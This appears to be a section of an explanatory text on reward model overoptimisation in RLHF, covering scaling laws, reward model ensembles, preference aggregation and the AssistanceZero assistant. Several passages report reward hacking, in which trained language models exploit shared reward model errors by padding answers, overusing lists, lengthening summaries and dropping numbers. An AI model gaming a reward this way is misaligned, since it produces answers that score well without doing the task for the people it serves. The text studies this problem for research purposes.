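Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training pushes a reward model's score too high. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy and checked them with the gold model.

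The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 2.4 for 1,000 answers and 3.2 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000.

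Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation than a smaller one, but did not over-optimise more. These results show how a small reward model diverges from a large one, but do not cover any errors the large one makes about what people prefer.

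Developers can also train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but this does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still cites the 2022 experiment as the closest earlier work, but notes that the experiment produced no explicit law for the amount of preference data.

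### Combining several scores

Averaging the scores of an ensemble helps only if its members differ. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained each member on the same data with a different random seed, which changed the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the data. Eisenstein and colleagues also varied the seed used in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from general text. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes an ensemble of three members, each trained on its own random resample of the data.

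Ensembles take less compute when their members share most of their parameters. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three output layers on one network and got gold scores similar to those of three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other variants, including small add-on sets of weights for each member and a single model made by averaging the members' parameters.

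Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The variance is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean, and λ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement. The following example has five members and λ = 0.5.

| Reply | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
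| Off-topic | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Plain and correct | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Padded | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If only the first two replies are available, the mean picks the off-topic one, while both cautious rules pick the correct one because the fifth member gives the off-topic reply a low score. But if all five members score padding too highly, every rule picks the padded reply.

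Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the three rules are special cases or approximations of one formula. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) For k members with scores r₁ to rₖ, the combined score is

−b × log[ (1/k) × Σ exp(−rᵢ / b) ]

where b is a positive number that sets how much weight the low scores get. For the off-topic reply, the formula gives 1.78 at b = 10, −0.42 at b = 1 and −1.84 at b = 0.1. As b grows, the result approaches the mean of 2, and as b shrinks, it approaches the minimum of −2.

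When the possible scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the mean minus (variance / 2b). This version can be very inaccurate for other distributions. At b = 0.1, it gives the off-topic reply a score of −18, although no member scores it below −2. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles, because the finer shape of the distribution is even harder to estimate from a few scores than the variance is. But with five members, the variance estimate also has a typical error of about 71%.

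### What ensembles gain and what they miss

Afrin and Shihab tested every combination of five scoring models on grade-school maths problems. A small language model wrote up to 32 answers to each problem, and each combination picked one. On the 120 test problems, the mean of all five models' scores picked a correct answer 12 times, and the single model that had done best on earlier data did so 9 times. For 44 of the problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct.

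Across all combinations, five models picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one model did, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. The ensemble's score also overstated the quality of the chosen answer by less. None of the more elaborate rules, including the minimum and a penalty for disagreement, clearly picked better answers than the plain mean. The test covered one task and one language model, which got only 3% of its answers right, so other settings may give different results.

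Correlated errors limit the gain. If J members have equally large errors and the average correlation between those errors is ρ, the ensemble reduces random error as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent members would. In another of their tests, four members were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of members would be worth only about 1.8.

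Disagreement among the members doesn't reveal the error they share. If all five score a reply 3, its true quality may be 3, or it may be −4, with every member 7 too high. The scores are the same in both cases, so someone has to check the reply another way. Shared error also matters more when more answers are compared. For errors without unusually heavy tails, Afrin and Shihab's upper limit on the expected loss of quality grows with the square root of log K, where K is the number of answers compared. Going from 32 answers to 1,024 raises the limit by about 41%.

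Earlier results looked more encouraging. Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the gold model's labels because human raters often disagree. With 44-million-parameter proxies, using a five-member ensemble instead of a single member improved the average final gold score in best-of-n sampling by up to about 30% without flipped labels and 75% with them.

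Taking the minimum of the reward models' scores, or penalising their variance, prevented over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling, even with 12,500 answers per prompt. Using the plain mean still led to over-optimisation when some labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, both methods reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. A single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

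Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion with human preference data. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, using five fine-tuning seeds for each of five pretraining runs. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they often disagreed about the answers that optimisation selected. When two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

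They then tested ensembles of five on summaries of Reddit posts. They used a larger reward model to measure how often the selected summary beat one from the original language model.

| Reward model used for selection | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Five models from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five models from different pretraining runs | 90.0% |

These figures use the mean, which usually did about as well as any other rule. Greater variety among the ensemble's members helped, but the members still shared some preferences that training could exploit. In one set of preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers used a list format. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the language model's answers used one. In another task, the summaries doubled in length. When the goal was factual accuracy, they became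 shorter and left out numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning moves the language model's answers far from the training data, where all the members of the ensemble make similar mistakes. Their scores then agree most closely on the answers where a warning is most needed. Caution earlier in training may not help either, since *Pessimism's Paradox* reports that keeping a model closer to its starting point in an initial stage can increase reward hacking when training continues.

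### How an ensemble differs from Dewey's agent

Both methods average several scores, but Dewey weights them by the agent's credence that each candidate is right. An ensemble normally has three to ten members with equal weights. In an ensemble of five, each member gets a weight of 20%, but nobody has judged it 20% likely to be the right utility function. All five are fitted to similar data, and all of them may be far from the right function.

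Dewey's agent would also revise its weights. Suppose a person prefers the correct reply from the earlier example to the off-topic one. The formula for choices gives this preference a probability of about 0.12 if one of the four members that scored the off-topic reply higher is right, and 0.95 if the fifth is right. An agent that started with a credence of 0.2 in each member would raise its credence in the fifth to about 0.67, and the off-topic reply's average score would fall from 2 to about −0.3. An ordinary ensemble would still score it at 2 until its developers retrained the members.

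Some developers periodically collect new comparisons and retrain their reward models. But Coste and colleagues kept theirs fixed throughout optimisation, and they leave open whether ensembles would help as much with regular retraining. After reinforcement learning, the language model answers without using the ensemble. It has no credences that a user's reply could change, so the ensemble gives it no reason to ask a question.

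The spread of an ensemble's scores is a poor substitute for credences unless it matches how often the ensemble's members are wrong. Hahami and colleagues note that ordinary reward models provide no measure of uncertainty. Training also tends to give the same label to a preference held with 51% confidence and one held with 99%. They suggest recording the raters' confidence, or replacing a model's final layer with one that outputs a probability distribution. Either change would bring an ensemble closer to an agent with credences, but neither would add a candidate utility function that is missing from the ensemble.

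### One person's values and a group's disagreement

In the three-option example, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are the agent's credences that U1, U2 and U3, respectively, are the right utility function. Suppose they are instead the shares of a group whose members value the options according to those functions. B still has the highest average, 7.1. Asking more people will make the agent surer of the shares, but it will not show that one function is right. If the agent is helping one member of the group, it can still gain by learning which function that person has.

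*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) treats disagreement among ensemble members and variation in human raters' estimates as separate kinds of uncertainty. Its method lowers the reward for each.

A single reward model trained on a group's comparisons ranks options by Borda count, meaning how often people prefer each one to the alternatives, rather than by the group's average utility. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for unlimited data that cover all pairs of options equally. In the three-option example, the Borda count put A first, with 1.25 points to B's 1.1, so a reward model trained on this group would score A highest even though B has the highest average utility.

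More comparisons cannot fix this, because they record which option someone prefers but not by how much. If B were worth 1 instead of 7 under U1, every person would still make the same choices, but B's average would fall to 3.5 and A's would be the highest. No method that uses only the choices can tell the two situations apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model does rank options by average utility if people's differences act like random noise that affects every option in the same way.

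They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A reward model trained on everyone's choices will favour leaving the information out, even if the information is a slight nuisance to most users and extremely valuable to the rest. Giving more weight to strong preferences would help the low-income students, but it could also give a few people with extreme views too much influence.

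The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. The 30% of the group with U2 like C best, like B almost as much, and place no value on A. If they claim to prefer B to C, B's count rises from 1.1 to 1.4 points, and the reward model scores B above A.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model output a probability distribution over possible scores instead of one number. The spread represents disagreement in the data, so it need not shrink as the data grow. They tested this on a data set in which some raters were told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without giving the model those instructions. They then checked how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

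| Training data and scoring method | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy at judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, mean of the distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, low end of the distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The low end is a score that the answer has only a 1% chance of falling below, according to the model. Using the low end instead of a single score roughly halved the rate, with little loss of accuracy. Using the distribution's mean did worse than the single score, so the distribution alone did not help. The experiment tested only the reward models' rankings, so it does not show how a chatbot trained on these scores would behave.

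### An assistant that learns its goal while acting

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a system much closer to Dewey's agent. Its assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the blueprint of the house, so the assistant has to infer the goal from what the person does. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies of this kind.

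The assistant does not list the goals. A neural network looks at everything that has happened so far and predicts which of ten block types, including air, belongs at each position in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. The two players share a reward of 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one. If the assistant thinks a block is correct with probability p, placing it has an expected immediate reward of

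p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

The assistant therefore expects to gain from placing the block immediately if p is above 1/2. As with the 300 household objects, the average over a huge pool requires fairly few numbers because the score is a sum over separate parts.

The network also predicts the person's next action. The assistant uses both predictions to search through possible sequences of moves, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess and Go. To train the assistant, the researchers needed a simulated builder. To make one, they recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions, trained a model to imitate them, and combined the model with planning so that it built about as fast as people do.

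Proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method, did badly at the same task. It had to learn both what the person wanted and how to act on it from a single noisy reward, and early in training it mostly learned not to build. In tests with a simpler simulated builder, its best version built about 7% of the house, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared their assistant with two systems trained in a similar way to language models. One learned to predict what a builder would do next, and the other had further training on recordings of an expert human assistant.

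| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | n/a |
| Predicts the builder's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

These results come from the simulated builder, but a study with real people had similar results. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the system that imitated an expert 1.7, and an expert human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often removed the others, so it treated the correction as evidence about the rest of the house.

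Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, because raters would have had to judge single moves, such as a step left or up, which are hard to assess in isolation.

The experiment shows that an agent can act on beliefs about an enormous number of goals without considering each one. It also avoids several difficulties that Dewey did not resolve, because every goal is a complete blueprint, all the scores share a scale, and the researchers could train the network on houses whose blueprints they already knew. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses.

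Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the method to chatbots. One language model would play a user with a task hidden from the assistant, and another would judge whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions when the task was unclear. But the judge would be another learned scoring model, so training could exploit its errors too.
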